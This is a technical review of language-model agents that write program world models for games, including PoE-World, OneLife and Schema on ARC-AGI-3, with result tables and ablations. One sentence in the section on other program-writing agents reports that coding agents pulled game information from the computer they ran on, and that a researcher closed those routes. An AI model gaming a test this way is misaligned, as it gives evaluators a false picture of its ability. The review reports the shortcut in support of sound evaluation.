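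A language model writes the program from recorded trajectories and then repairs it using up to 16 counterexamples at a time. The harness accepts a repair only if it reduces errors on a separate set of trajectories, which helps to reject code that just memorises the examples. In one version of PatchWorld, removing the repair step lowered success from 72.9% to 65.0%. The benefit depends on the language model. Repair removed 78.6% of the errors on the separate set with Qwen3-Coder but only 11.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The separate trajectories came from the same kind of agent as the training ones, so they may miss the same rare situations.

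Bai and colleagues measured prediction with a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words of the predicted observation match those of the real one. They measured success by having an agent consider up to eight actions, predict the result of each, and let a language model choose one.

| World model | Prediction score | Success in play |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | – | 74.4% |
| Language model trained to predict observations | 0.85 | 63.5% |
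| WorldCoder, adapted to text | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| PatchWorld | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld with stored observations | 0.69 | 72.9% |

The trained language model predicted best by a wide margin but had the lowest success rate in the table. Bai and colleagues explain that much of the text in an observation is the same whichever action the agent takes. Predicting a page's layout correctly, for example, raises the prediction score but doesn't help the agent choose between two products. WorldCoder's result is weak evidence about the original method, which was designed for complete symbolic states.

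The two versions of PatchWorld are weaker evidence for the same point. Storing exact observations from training raised the prediction score from 0.57 to 0.69 but lowered the success rate by 3.5 points. More than two-thirds of that drop comes from the maze, where every success rate is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests very few test mazes. In ALFWorld, ReAct without a world model succeeded in 17.5% of episodes, and every agent that looked ahead did worse, including PatchWorld at 6.0%.

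## Many small programs with learned weights: PoE-World and OneLife

WorldCoder keeps every mechanic in one program, and a single wrong prediction makes that program fail its check. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides the world model into hundreds of short programs, all written by a language model. One might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that the player's horizontal speed is −2 if the player is on a platform and the action is "left". "PoE" stands for "product of experts". Each program is an expert on one aspect of the next state, and the harness multiplies their predictions, using weights it learns from the recorded transitions.

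### From short programs to one prediction

PoE-World plays Atari games, in which objects move by pixels rather than grid cells. A separate object detector lists the objects on the screen with their positions and speeds. GPT-4o reads a few recorded steps at a time, along with the changes to one type of object, and lists possible causes. For example, touching a ladder might set the player's vertical speed to −4. It then turns each cause into a Python function that changes one attribute. Ten procedures do this with different prompts. Some look for how objects move by themselves, and others look for how they react to contact, appear or vanish.

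Each function gives one definite answer. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that this worked much better than asking GPT-4o for probabilities, presumably because ordinary Python is far more common in its training data. The harness turns the answer into a probability distribution that peaks at the predicted value and gives every other value a little probability. The distribution is uniform for any attribute that the function doesn't set, and for all attributes when the function's condition doesn't hold.

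The combined prediction is

p(o′ | h) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(o′ | h)^θᵢ, taken over all programs i

Here o′ is the next observation, h is the history of observations and actions, pᵢ is program i's prediction, and θᵢ is that program's weight. The sign ∝ means that the harness divides the products by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1. It does this separately for each attribute of each object, on the assumption that the attributes are independent once the history is known. Without that assumption, it would have to add up the products for every possible screen.

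In this invented example, the player is touching a wall and presses "right". Program A predicts that pressing "right" moves the player one step right, and has a weight of 1. Program B predicts that a player touching a wall stays put, and has a weight of 2.

| Next position | A | B | A × B² | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Same place | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 88% |
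| One step right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 11% |

If both weights were 1, staying and moving right would tie at 47% each. Away from the wall, B's prediction is uniform, so it multiplies all three values by the same number. That number cancels in the division, so A's prediction of 80% for moving right is unchanged.

### Fitting the weights to uncertain outcomes

The harness chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable. It maximises

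Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ)

over all recorded steps t, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. L-BFGS, a standard numerical method, does the fitting. The harness then deletes every program whose weight is below 0.01. When the agent has collected new transitions, GPT-4o writes more programs and the harness fits the weights again.

Weights let the world model learn how likely random outcomes are. Suppose a creature moves towards the player in 60% of the recorded steps, and otherwise stays put or moves away equally often. GPT-4o writes a program in which the creature always approaches, and the harness converts this into probabilities of 80% for approaching and 10% for each alternative. With a weight of θ, approaching is 8^θ times as likely as either alternative. A weight of 1 would keep the 80%, which is too high. The best weight, ignoring the penalty, is about 0.53, which gives 60%.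 WALL-E would delete the same rule at the first exception. The harness would delete the program if the creature approached in only a third of the steps, because the program would then be no better than chance and its weight would fall to zero.

The weights also correct for duplicate programs. If GPT-4o writes the same program twice and both copies have a weight of 1, an 80% prediction becomes 97%, although the evidence is no stronger. Giving each copy a weight of 0.5 brings it back to 80%.

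### Hidden and impossible states

One frame of a game can leave out something that affects the next, such as how long the player has been falling. Piriyakulkij and colleagues handle this by having each program read the whole history and work out what it needs. They point out that the common solution, adding a hidden variable to the state, would change the input and output of every program, including those that don't use it. In one printed example, a player who presses "right" and "fire" on a platform starts a jump, and the program lists the vertical speeds for the next seven steps. The history shows when the jump began, so the harness can select the right speed for each step. Reading the history helps only with hidden facts that earlier observations reveal.

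The programs only approximate the game's physics. When the player lands, for example, they predict a general downward path that can leave the player slightly inside the floor. GPT-4o therefore also writes hard constraints, such as that the player's feet are level with the top of a platform or that the player's body is centred on a ladder. A predicted state must satisfy at least one constraint but not necessarily all of them, because a player climbing down a ladder can overlap the platform the ladder is attached to.

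### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong, a table-tennis game, and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. Montezuma's Revenge is hard for reinforcement learning because the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. For each game, the agent received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, or under a minute of play. The demonstrations showed the main mechanics but not how to win, and the one for Montezuma's Revenge earned no reward.

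The agent then played for at most 3,000 steps before the evaluation. Planning one action at a time would be infeasible in Montezuma's Revenge, because eight actions over 100 steps allow 8¹⁰⁰ sequences. The planner first uses the world model to find which objects the player can reach from which others. It then looks for the shortest chain of object contacts that leads to the key, and plans the actions for one link at a time. If a link fails in the real game, the agent updates the world model and looks for another chain.

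The researchers also altered both games and provided no new demonstrations for the altered versions. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents. The altered Montezuma's Revenge stacks three copies of the lower part of the first room, with more skulls and ladders. Scores in Pong are the player's points minus the opponents' when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player collected the key.

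| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World was the only method to reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge, and it did so in the altered version too. But it lost at Pong by about 21 to 9 on average, and PPO overtook it there after more than a million steps. Its scores in Montezuma's Revenge were perfect, but only five of nine single runs reached the key, and four of nine in the altered version. The planner is partly random, so the researchers ran it three times with each learned world model and counted the repeats as part of training.

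The learned model can also reduce how much a conventional reinforcement learner has to practice in the real game. PPO trained first inside PoE-World's model needed 200,000 steps in the real game to do better than random play, compared with a million without that training.

On 1,000 frames of random play in Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's model predicted the complete next observation correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. It predicted single attributes of moving objects correctly 76% of the time, compared with 58% for WorldCoder. Removing the hard constraints hardly changed the accuracy on complete observations (30%), but successful runs fell from five to two out of nine. Nine runs are too few for a precise estimate. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints keep bad predictions usable over a long plan without correcting them.

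WorldCoder is the fairest comparison for PoE-World because it had the same demonstration, planner and $20 budget for language-model calls. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the room and sometimes fire bullets, neither of which the game allows. PoE-World's programs had more than 4,000 lines in total and correctly made the player's movement depend on platforms and ladders.

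Dividing the world model into many programs may not account for the whole difference. PoE-World also had ten writing procedures designed for moving objects, and the researchers supplied the function that detects contact. They repaired the object detector by hand for both games, which is why they didn't test more games. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a stronger model might write a longer single program correctly.

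### OneLife: laws from a single episode

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies weighted products to Crafter, the survival game on which Mars is based. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system, OneLife, gets no demonstration, goal or reward, and learns from one episode, which ends if the player dies. The researchers rebuilt Crafter to provide its complete state as structured text, including the map, the inventory and every creature.

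A language model first explores the game, with instructions to trigger as many hidden mechanics as it can. Its prompt describes the kind of game in general terms: there may be hostile creatures, tools may need several materials, and some resources may require a tool. It leaves out the specific rules, such as which materials a pickaxe takes. The language model survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with about 100 for a player acting at random.

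The harness then searches the record for each part of the state that changed. For every change, a language model writes one or more laws, each a code rule with a precondition and an effect. In one example, the precondition is that the player interacts with stone and owns a pickaxe, and the effect is to add a stone to the inventory and turn the block into grass. A fight with a zombie produces several laws, such as one for the player's lost health and another for the zombie's movement.

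OneLife predicts each attribute k of the next state with the laws that apply to it:

p(k = v | s, a) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(k = v | s, a)^θᵢ, taken over the active laws that predict k

Here v is a possible value of the attribute and φᵢ is the prediction of law i. A law is active if its precondition holds in state s for action a. Suppose the player steps right while a zombie steps left. The laws for player movement and zombie movement both make predictions, so the fitting procedure adjusts their weights according to how accurate those predictions are. A law about the inventory is not active, so this transition doesn't affect its weight.

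Khan and colleagues argue that PoE-World's predictions become noisy in a complex environment because irrelevant programs contribute uniform distributions. But under the formula, an exactly uniform prediction cancels out and provides no signal for changing that program's weight. If OneLife does better, the cause is probably another difference in how the two systems write and fit their programs.

Laws can also contradict each other. One printed law keeps skeletons still, and another lets them move by up to one cell along each axis. Crafter's skeletons do both at different times, so the harness keeps both laws and uses the weights to balance them. It does not try to predict the game's random number generator. Khan and colleagues explain that it could in principle, because the rebuilt game stores the generator's state, but the model would have to copy the order in which the game updates its creatures.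 A law about how zombies usually behave would be more useful and easier to test.

### Ranking true states and generating new ones

Khan and colleagues evaluated the learned laws with two kinds of measure in short scripted scenarios, each designed to test one mechanic, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie.

For the ranking measure, the world model assigns a probability to the true next state and to several false ones that break a rule of the game. For example, a creature may teleport across the map, or a player who makes a wooden pickaxe may receive a stone sword. There are 7 to 11 candidates, including the true state. The researchers report how often the true state ranked first and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the true state's position, so a model that always ranked it second would score 0.5.

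The closeness measure is the number of edits needed to turn the next state generated by the world model into the true one. The table shows averages over ten trials.

| World model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weights fitted as in PoE-World | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
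| OneLife's laws, no fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife ranked the true state first more often than any other method, but it still ranked a false state first more than four times out of five. Fitting the weights improved the ranking but made no real difference to how close the predicted states were to the true ones. A predicted state needed about nine edits to match the true one, or 6% of the entries in a state. Most entries stay the same from one step to the next, so a model that simply copied the present state might also need few edits. Khan and colleagues do not include such a model in the comparison.

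WorldCoder's result fits its design, since a program that gives one fixed result can't represent the random movements of Crafter's creatures.

The PoE-World baseline is a reconstruction. The original programs were too specific to Atari, so Khan and colleagues gave the baseline OneLife's exploration and laws and kept only PoE-World's method of fitting the weights. They consider this a stronger baseline than the original. Yet it did worse than the same laws with no fitted weights, which suggests that PoE-World's fitting method works poorly with these laws. The result is only weak evidence of how PoE-World would do with programs written for it.

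OneLife had a higher mean reciprocal rank than this baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. The scenarios cover collecting six resources, making six tools, placing four kinds of object, eating a cow or a plant, waking up, fighting zombies and skeletons, and movement. OneLife did no better than the baseline in the other seven, and Khan and colleagues do not discuss why. Some of those seven may involve mechanics that the explorer never reached, so both methods had to rely on the language model's guesses. If the two methods were equally good and the scenarios independent, OneLife would still win 16 or more about 5% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence that OneLife is better.

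The researchers also tested whether the learned laws could be used to compare plans. For each of three tasks, they wrote one good plan and one poor plan by hand and ran both in the learned model and in the real game. OneLife ranked the better plan higher in all three tasks, though random guessing would do this one time in eight. It correctly predicted that a player who tries to mine stone without a pickaxe gets none, while one who makes a pickaxe first gets three. In the fighting task, making a sword first doubled the damage per second in the real game, from 1.0 to 2.0, but OneLife predicted an increase from 1.67 to only 2.03. Because it underestimated the sword's benefit, it might have ranked a slightly worse plan with a sword no higher than fighting at once. The tests also don't show whether a planner using the laws could find a good plan itself.

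### Repair and growth

When PoE-World makes a wrong prediction, GPT-4o can write another short program without changing the existing code. This removes the main danger of repairing a single long program, which is that an edit will break code that already works. GPT-4o also never has to read all 4,000 lines at once.

A repair can still affect predictions elsewhere, because the harness refits the weights after adding programs. If a new program explains some of what an older one explained, the older one may lose weight, which weakens its predictions in situations that no other program covers. Each program also has a single weight for all situations, so one that is reliable on platforms but poor on ladders gets a compromise weight unless the language model splits it.

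Changing a law's weight cannot fix some errors. The law for making a stone pickaxe printed in the OneLife paper checks that the player has wood and stone, but not that there is a table nearby, which Crafter requires. If the explorer only ever made the pickaxe beside a table, nothing in the record contradicts the law. If it also tried elsewhere and failed, the law's weight would fall, which would make the prediction less certain beside a table too. The law needs the missing condition, but OneLife generates laws about an aspect of the state only when that aspect has changed. A failed attempt leaves the inventory unchanged, so it does not lead to a new law about the inventory.

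### Joint effects need their own programs

Multiplying predictions works if each program's prediction remains useful when other programs apply. This holds in the wall example above, where B only has to outweigh A. Multiplying would fail if walking into a wall bounced the player one step back to the left. Both A and B give that position a probability of 0.1, the lowest either assigns, so no pair of positive weights can make it the most likely position, however many bounces the agent has recorded.

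The world model needs a third program, C, that applies when the player presses "right" while touching a wall. If C gives the left position a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, it needs a weight above 2 to outweigh A and B, and a weight of 3 raises the probability of a bounce to 88%. The harness can learn that weight, but the language model first has to write C, and it can find out that C is needed only from a transition where both conditions hold. An agent that has pressed "right" only in the open and touched walls only while standing still has no such transition, and learning weights does not solve this identifiability problem.

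The published experiments hardly test such cases. The altered Atari games contain more objects in new arrangements, but the mechanics are the same, so touching one skull has the same effect as touching another. Crafter does have joint requirements, and one law can state several of them, but Khan and colleagues don't test whether laws that combine conditions perform differently from laws with only one.

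Both systems also assume that the attributes of the next state are independent of each other. The law for moving skeletons allows three values for the horizontal position and three for the vertical one. If the three values for each coordinate are equally likely, four of the nine combinations are diagonal moves, and together they have a probability of 44%. Crafter's creatures never move diagonally. No choice of weights can remove the diagonal moves while keeping the four legal ones, because whether a move is legal depends on both coordinates together. PoE-World's hard constraints can rule out some impossible combinations, but its harness fits the weights without taking those constraints into account.

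### Mechanics that never came up

Khan and colleagues call exploration "a significant bottleneck". Their explorer often failed to discover what advanced tools require, and it forgot things it had learned earlier in the episode. PoE-World avoids much of this problem because a person chose a demonstration that shows the main mechanics.

A language model can still write a law for something it has not seen. OneLife's prompt invites such guesses, for example about other recipes after the explorer has discovered one. But if a law's precondition never holds in the record, its weight has no effect on how well the laws explain that record. Fitting therefore leaves the weight at its initial value, whether the guess is right or wrong.

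In ordinary Crafter, many guesses are probably right, because GPT-4 already knew most of the game's rules and action names such as "make stone pickaxe" reveal part of the tool chain. The same guesses would often be wrong in an altered world like those of Mars, and Khan and colleagues did not test OneLife in such a world. To test a law that has never been active, an agent would need an experiment designed to trigger it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues leave exploration to future work, but they compare it to software testing and suggest that methods for finding errors in programs could help an agent decide what to try next.

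## An agent that tests its own program as it plays: Schema

PoE-World and OneLife leave open how an agent should choose its experiments, and in WorldCoder a fixed procedure selects which draft of the program GPT-4 repairs next. Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, leaves both decisions to the frozen language model that is playing. The model writes a program of the environment and decides when to revise it. It can use the program to search for a way to win or to test an uncertain rule. The harness records transitions and compares the program with them.

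The agent also starts with less information than WorldCoder, which received a list of objects and a goal in English. Schema's agent may receive only a grid of coloured cells, so it has to work out which cells form an object, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Zeng and colleagues tested it mainly on a set of games called ARC-AGI-3, but also on text games and a large maze.

### ARC-AGI-3

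*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no explanation of the actions or the goal. The designers avoid words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so players can rely only on basic ideas, such as objects persisting and colliding.

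Each game has several mechanics and at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls; later levels combine what the player has learned. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones on which the foundation itself tests models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition.

The main measure is relative human action efficiency (RHAE), which compares the agent with people playing for the first time. Ten people tried each game. For level l, hₗ is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranking person among those who completed it, such as the third best of five, and aₗ is the agent's number. If the agent completes the first k of L levels, its score for the game is the smaller of two values:

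(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Σ l · min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L), summed over the completed levels

Later levels therefore count for more. Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% of the credit for a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The first value caps the score so that speed on early levels can't make up for later levels the agent never completes. In the game LF52, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 with Schema completed five of ten levels. The cap was 15/55, or 27.3%, and the agent scored 23.8%.

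RHAE counts only actions in the game. An agent can think, run code or search through thousands of simulated moves without losing points.

### Write, replay, search, act

The program P that the agent writes has a fixed interface:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The program takes the current observation o, the action a and an internal state z, and returns a predicted observation and an updated internal state. The internal state holds whatever the agent needs to remember but can no longer see on the screen. One part of the program turns the grid into objects with properties, and another part contains the rules for what actions do to them.

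To check the program, the harness replays the recorded transitions and lists every one the program gets wrong, with the predicted and actual results. The predictions include whether a level ends. When a new level starts, the harness checks only that the program predicted the level change, since the program can't predict the next layout.

The agent can then plan without using any actions. It writes a test for the kind of state it wants to reach, which may be the end of the level, a point along the way, or a situation that would settle an open question about the rules. It also chooses a search method and limits how long the search can run. The harness searches simulated states and returns a sequence of actions or reports that it found none.

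Finally, the agent commits to a sequence of actions, and the harness carries them out one at a time. As long as each result matches the prediction, the harness continues without calling the language model. At the first mismatch, it discards the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected transition to the agent. Schema replans only when a prediction fails or a plan ends, whereas model-predictive control, on which WALL-E is modelled, replans after every action.

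### From a surprise to a new rule

In the game LS20, the player carries a symbol that must match a goal in shape and colour. On the third level, the agent moved onto a marker that its program did not cover. The program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness dropped the remaining actions. In a replay of the record, the program predicted 138 of 139 transitions correctly, missing only the colour change.

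The agent added the marker's effect to the program, and the next replay matched all 139 transitions. The agent then ran a breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences of actions before longer ones. The search examined 795 distinct simulated states and found a way to finish the level in 15 steps.

The agent had seen only one colour change, since the old program had explained the first 138 transitions without any rule for changing colour. The marker might always turn the symbol blue, or it might move the symbol to the next colour in a cycle. Replaying the record can't show which rule is right, because both fit that one example. If the agent picks the wrong rule, a later contact with the marker will produce another mismatch, and the agent will lose one action instead of a whole plan.

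### Results on the public games

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with two other kinds of harness running the same models. The foundation's basic harness provides no tools. The coding harnesses, Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, let the agent keep notes, write programs and run them. The table shows average RHAE over the 25 public games.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Games completed with Schema |
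|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 |

In the basic harness, the scores were between 1.2% and 20.2%. The coding harness is the more informative comparison because its agent could also write and test a program. Fable 5 completed 14 games in the coding harness and all 25 in Schema. Across all 183 levels, Fable 5 in Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

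Schema was still slower than the baseline on some levels. In the game G50T, for example, it scored only 96.4% even though it used fewer actions in total than the baseline (486 against 879).

Each of the four results, including the one for Fable 5, comes from a single model. An earlier announcement by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 98.98% for two models combined. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed every game with a score below 80, and the higher score counted.

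The training data of all three models ends before the foundation released the public games in March 2026, so it is unlikely to include them. But people who build a harness can study the games, and *ARC-AGI-3* shows how this can distort results. Researchers designed harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. Schema contains no rules for particular games, and it completed BP35 with three of the four configurations. However, the foundation made the public games easier than the private ones and does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress.

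### What each part contributes

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran these tests with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that have the longest human baselines, allowing at most 2,000 actions per game.

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay of the record | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Prose in place of the program | 58.8% |
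| No checking during execution | 52.4% |

In the main experiment, the complete version averaged 84.8% on the same ten games with the same model. The limit on actions doesn't explain the difference, because the agent there reached its last completed level in each game within 1,000 actions. Two runs of the same system can apparently differ by 12 points, and removing replay, search or the program lowers the score by about that much. Only the loss from removing checks during execution, 20.5 points, is clearly larger. The recorded games give a better idea of what each part does.

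Replay matters because a repair can break a rule that used to work. In AR25, the agent moves shapes and mirror lines until the shapes and their reflections cover a set of targets. The arrow keys move whichever object is selected, so the program has to identify that object. On the third level, a target partly hid the selection marker, and the agent without replay revised its method of finding the marker. The old program had correctly predicted all 16 transitions from the first level, which the agent had already finished, but the revised program predicted only one of them correctly. Agreement with the whole record fell from 97.7% (42 of 43 transitions) to 65.2% (30 of 46).

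Later revisions in the same run introduced another error. When a mirrored piece moves one cell, its reflection also moves one cell, but the program now predicted two. The agent's record contained evidence against both changes, but the agent had no tool for running the program on that record. With replay, the final program for this game reproduced 267 of 268 transitions.

An accurate program is also of limited use if the agent has to plan without search. On the fifth level of LS20, a moving marker rotates the symbol, so the player has to meet the marker at the right moment and still have enough energy to reach the goal. The agent without search entered this level with a program that matched all 252 recorded transitions. It had to reason out its routes itself and took 233 actions, while complete Schema took 65.

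Checking predictions during execution limits the damage from a wrong rule. On the second level of LS20, a version of the agent without these checks had the wrong rule that refuelling stations could be used more than once, and it committed to 43 actions that depended on returning to one. The first action contradicted the rule, because the station disappeared when the player left it, but the harness carried out the other 42 actions and the player ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed.

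### Prose against programs

The comparison with the prose version is one of the few direct tests of whether an agent does better keeping its rules in a program than in English notes. Both versions used the same model, games and limit on actions, and the one with the program scored 14 points higher.

However, the harness can run a program but not an English description, so an agent that keeps its rules in prose has to do any prediction and planning itself. The agent that had a program but no search scored about the same as the agent with prose (59.2% and 58.8%). Scores varied so much between runs that this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that a large part of the program's value comes from using it to search.

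This helped on the fifth level of the game CN04, where the agent has to move and rotate pieces so that their connectors meet without the pieces overlapping, and one piece grows when the agent acts on it. The agent that used prose kept going back over the rules for connecting pieces and needed 1,219 actions. Complete Schema needed 279. It stored the pieces and their connectors as sets of cells, and its program went through the possible arrangements until it found one that paired all 14 connectors.

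The version with a program but no checking during execution scored lower than the version with prose. A program makes it easy to commit to a long plan, and when one of the program's rules is wrong, a long plan wastes more actions than a short one.

### Hidden rules in short strings

ARC-AGI-3 tests perception and planning as well as rule learning. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate rule learning with 70 text games whose screens are usually a single line of characters. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many games have a "creative mode" where players can experiment without using up the steps allowed for a level. Each game was solved by at least one person on their first attempt.

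The main difficulty in these games is finding the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without help and 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it the rules in plain English. In Mars, by contrast, the true rules only partly helped GPT-4, which still had to survive and carry out long plans.

A more elaborate harness did not help in these tests. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with a general-purpose agent harness than with the basic one. Prime Agent, a harness that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did not improve Claude Opus 5's results on the two hardest of the seven tiers.

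Schema improved on the basic harness. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Their headline result comes from one run at maximum effort, in which Schema won all 21 games, compared with 19 for the basic harness. The averages over three runs are slightly lower.

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness, games won | Schema, games won |
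|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema more than doubled the number of wins at medium effort but added only about two at maximum effort, so the program seems to replace some of the reasoning that the model would otherwise need. Over all nine runs, Schema won 161 of 162 attempts in the first six tiers but only 17 of 27 in the hardest, where the basic harness won 5.

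One game shows how the agent narrows down a rule. The agent can ask whether strings of the letters a, b, c and d are acceptable, and must then classify eight new strings, losing a life for each mistake. On the third level, the game accepted "a", and the agent wrote a program in which acceptable strings end in "a". The game rejected "ba", so the agent added that they must also start with "a". The game then accepted "ac", which contradicted the program because it doesn't end in "a".

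The agent stopped basing its rule on letter positions and wrote that a string needs more a's than b's. It tested this with strings chosen to distinguish the two rules. The game accepted "baa", which starts with the wrong letter but has more a's than b's, and rejected "abba", which starts and ends with "a" but has equal numbers of each. After 12 questions, the program matched all 107 transitions that the harness could check, including those from earlier levels, and the agent classified all eight strings correctly. With the basic harness at the same effort, GPT-6 Astra got stuck on the third, fourth or fifth of the game's eight levels.

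Schema used about $3.40 worth of tokens per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness, even though it wrote and tested programs. It spent more on early levels and less on levels 9 to 14, as one would expect if the agent learns a rule once and then reuses it.

### An ice rule reused 25,000 actions later

MazeBench, by Jonathan and David Pappas, tests whether an agent can keep using what it has learned for much longer. Its single world has 256 connected rooms, 100 gems, and mechanics that include lifts, bridges, springs and ice. The agent sees a text drawing of the room it is in.

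In a 36-hour run, GPT-6 Astra with Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms in 27,819 actions. The same model in Codex had collected 23 gems and visited 113 rooms when its run ended after 20,673 actions. At that point, Schema had collected 30 gems and visited 133 rooms. Each harness had only one run.

Zeng and colleagues compare this with the median of the 50 best human players on the public leaderboard, which was 29 gems and 137 rooms. Schema took fewer actions than those players, who averaged 65,876. But the best of them collected 80 gems, and 33 gems would rank about 22nd. Schema had also slowed by the end, taking almost 4,800 actions to get from its 31st gem to its 32nd.

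The agent first met ice at action 2,629, when a single move carried the player across two tiles to a wall. It added sliding to the program and tested it with nine more moves, all of which matched the predictions. One of these slides ended on ordinary ground, so the agent learned that ordinary ground stops a slide, as a wall does. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it entered another room with an ice maze. It added the room's layout to the program without changing any of the 58 existing functions and classes, then searched for a route. The search returned 38 actions. Each had the predicted result, and the last yielded a gem.

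By then the harness had compressed the model's context at least 20 times, so the agent could not have relied on the original conversation. The agent was generalising to a new layout with the same dynamics. Written notes could also have preserved the rule, but they grew faster than the program. After about 20,000 actions, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while a version of the agent that kept its rules in prose had 6,133 lines of notes.

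### Other program-writing agents

Several groups built similar agents for ARC-AGI-3 at about the same time. The agent in Rodionov's *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) also writes a Python world model, checks it against earlier observations and plans with it. In addition, it simplifies the program, on the principle that a short explanation is more likely to hold in new situations. Rodionov also looked for ways a coding agent could get information about a game from the computer it runs on, and closed those that the agents had used.

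ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes two other designs. In OPINE-World, by Courtis, Li and Sanner, one agent plays, and a second rewrites the program and looks for faults in it. Tycho, by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, keeps one long conversation for each game and can have a separate agent build a program.

*Twin* (2026), which presents another agent of this kind, reports average scores on the public games of 93.3% for Twin, 78.4% for OPINE-World, 63.8% for the first version of Rodionov's agent and 61.1% for Codex. In late November 2026, the leaderboard listed Tycho at 100.0% and a later version of Rodionov's agent at 99.0%. The Tycho run cost $2,986 and Rodionov's cost $400.

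These scores don't show which design is best, because entries on the leaderboard can use different language models. But an executable world model doesn't guarantee success. DreamTeam, in which six agents build one together, scored 38.1% in May at a cost of $18,000.

### Results on hidden games

Zeng and colleagues could test Schema only on the public games, because the foundation does not release the others for general academic use. Results on the hidden games come mainly from the foundation's own tests of language models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and compresses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports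 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with this second type of harness.

Neither harness asks the model to write a program. Keeping the reasoning had helped before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Part of Schema's large lead over the basic harness may therefore come from giving the agent a lasting memory of any kind. For the strongest models, results on ARC-AGI-3 no longer show that a separate program model is needed.

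Even so, GPT-6 Astra tends to write down rules in a form close to code. ARC Prize found that in its notes, the model used a compact notation of its own for objects, positions and planned moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, these included separate files for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

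The DiG-bench results are better evidence that Schema helps a model of this strength. Battleday and colleagues' basic harness already keeps a model's reasoning between turns where the provider allows it. If Zeng and colleagues used that harness unchanged, the gain at medium effort can't come from memory alone.

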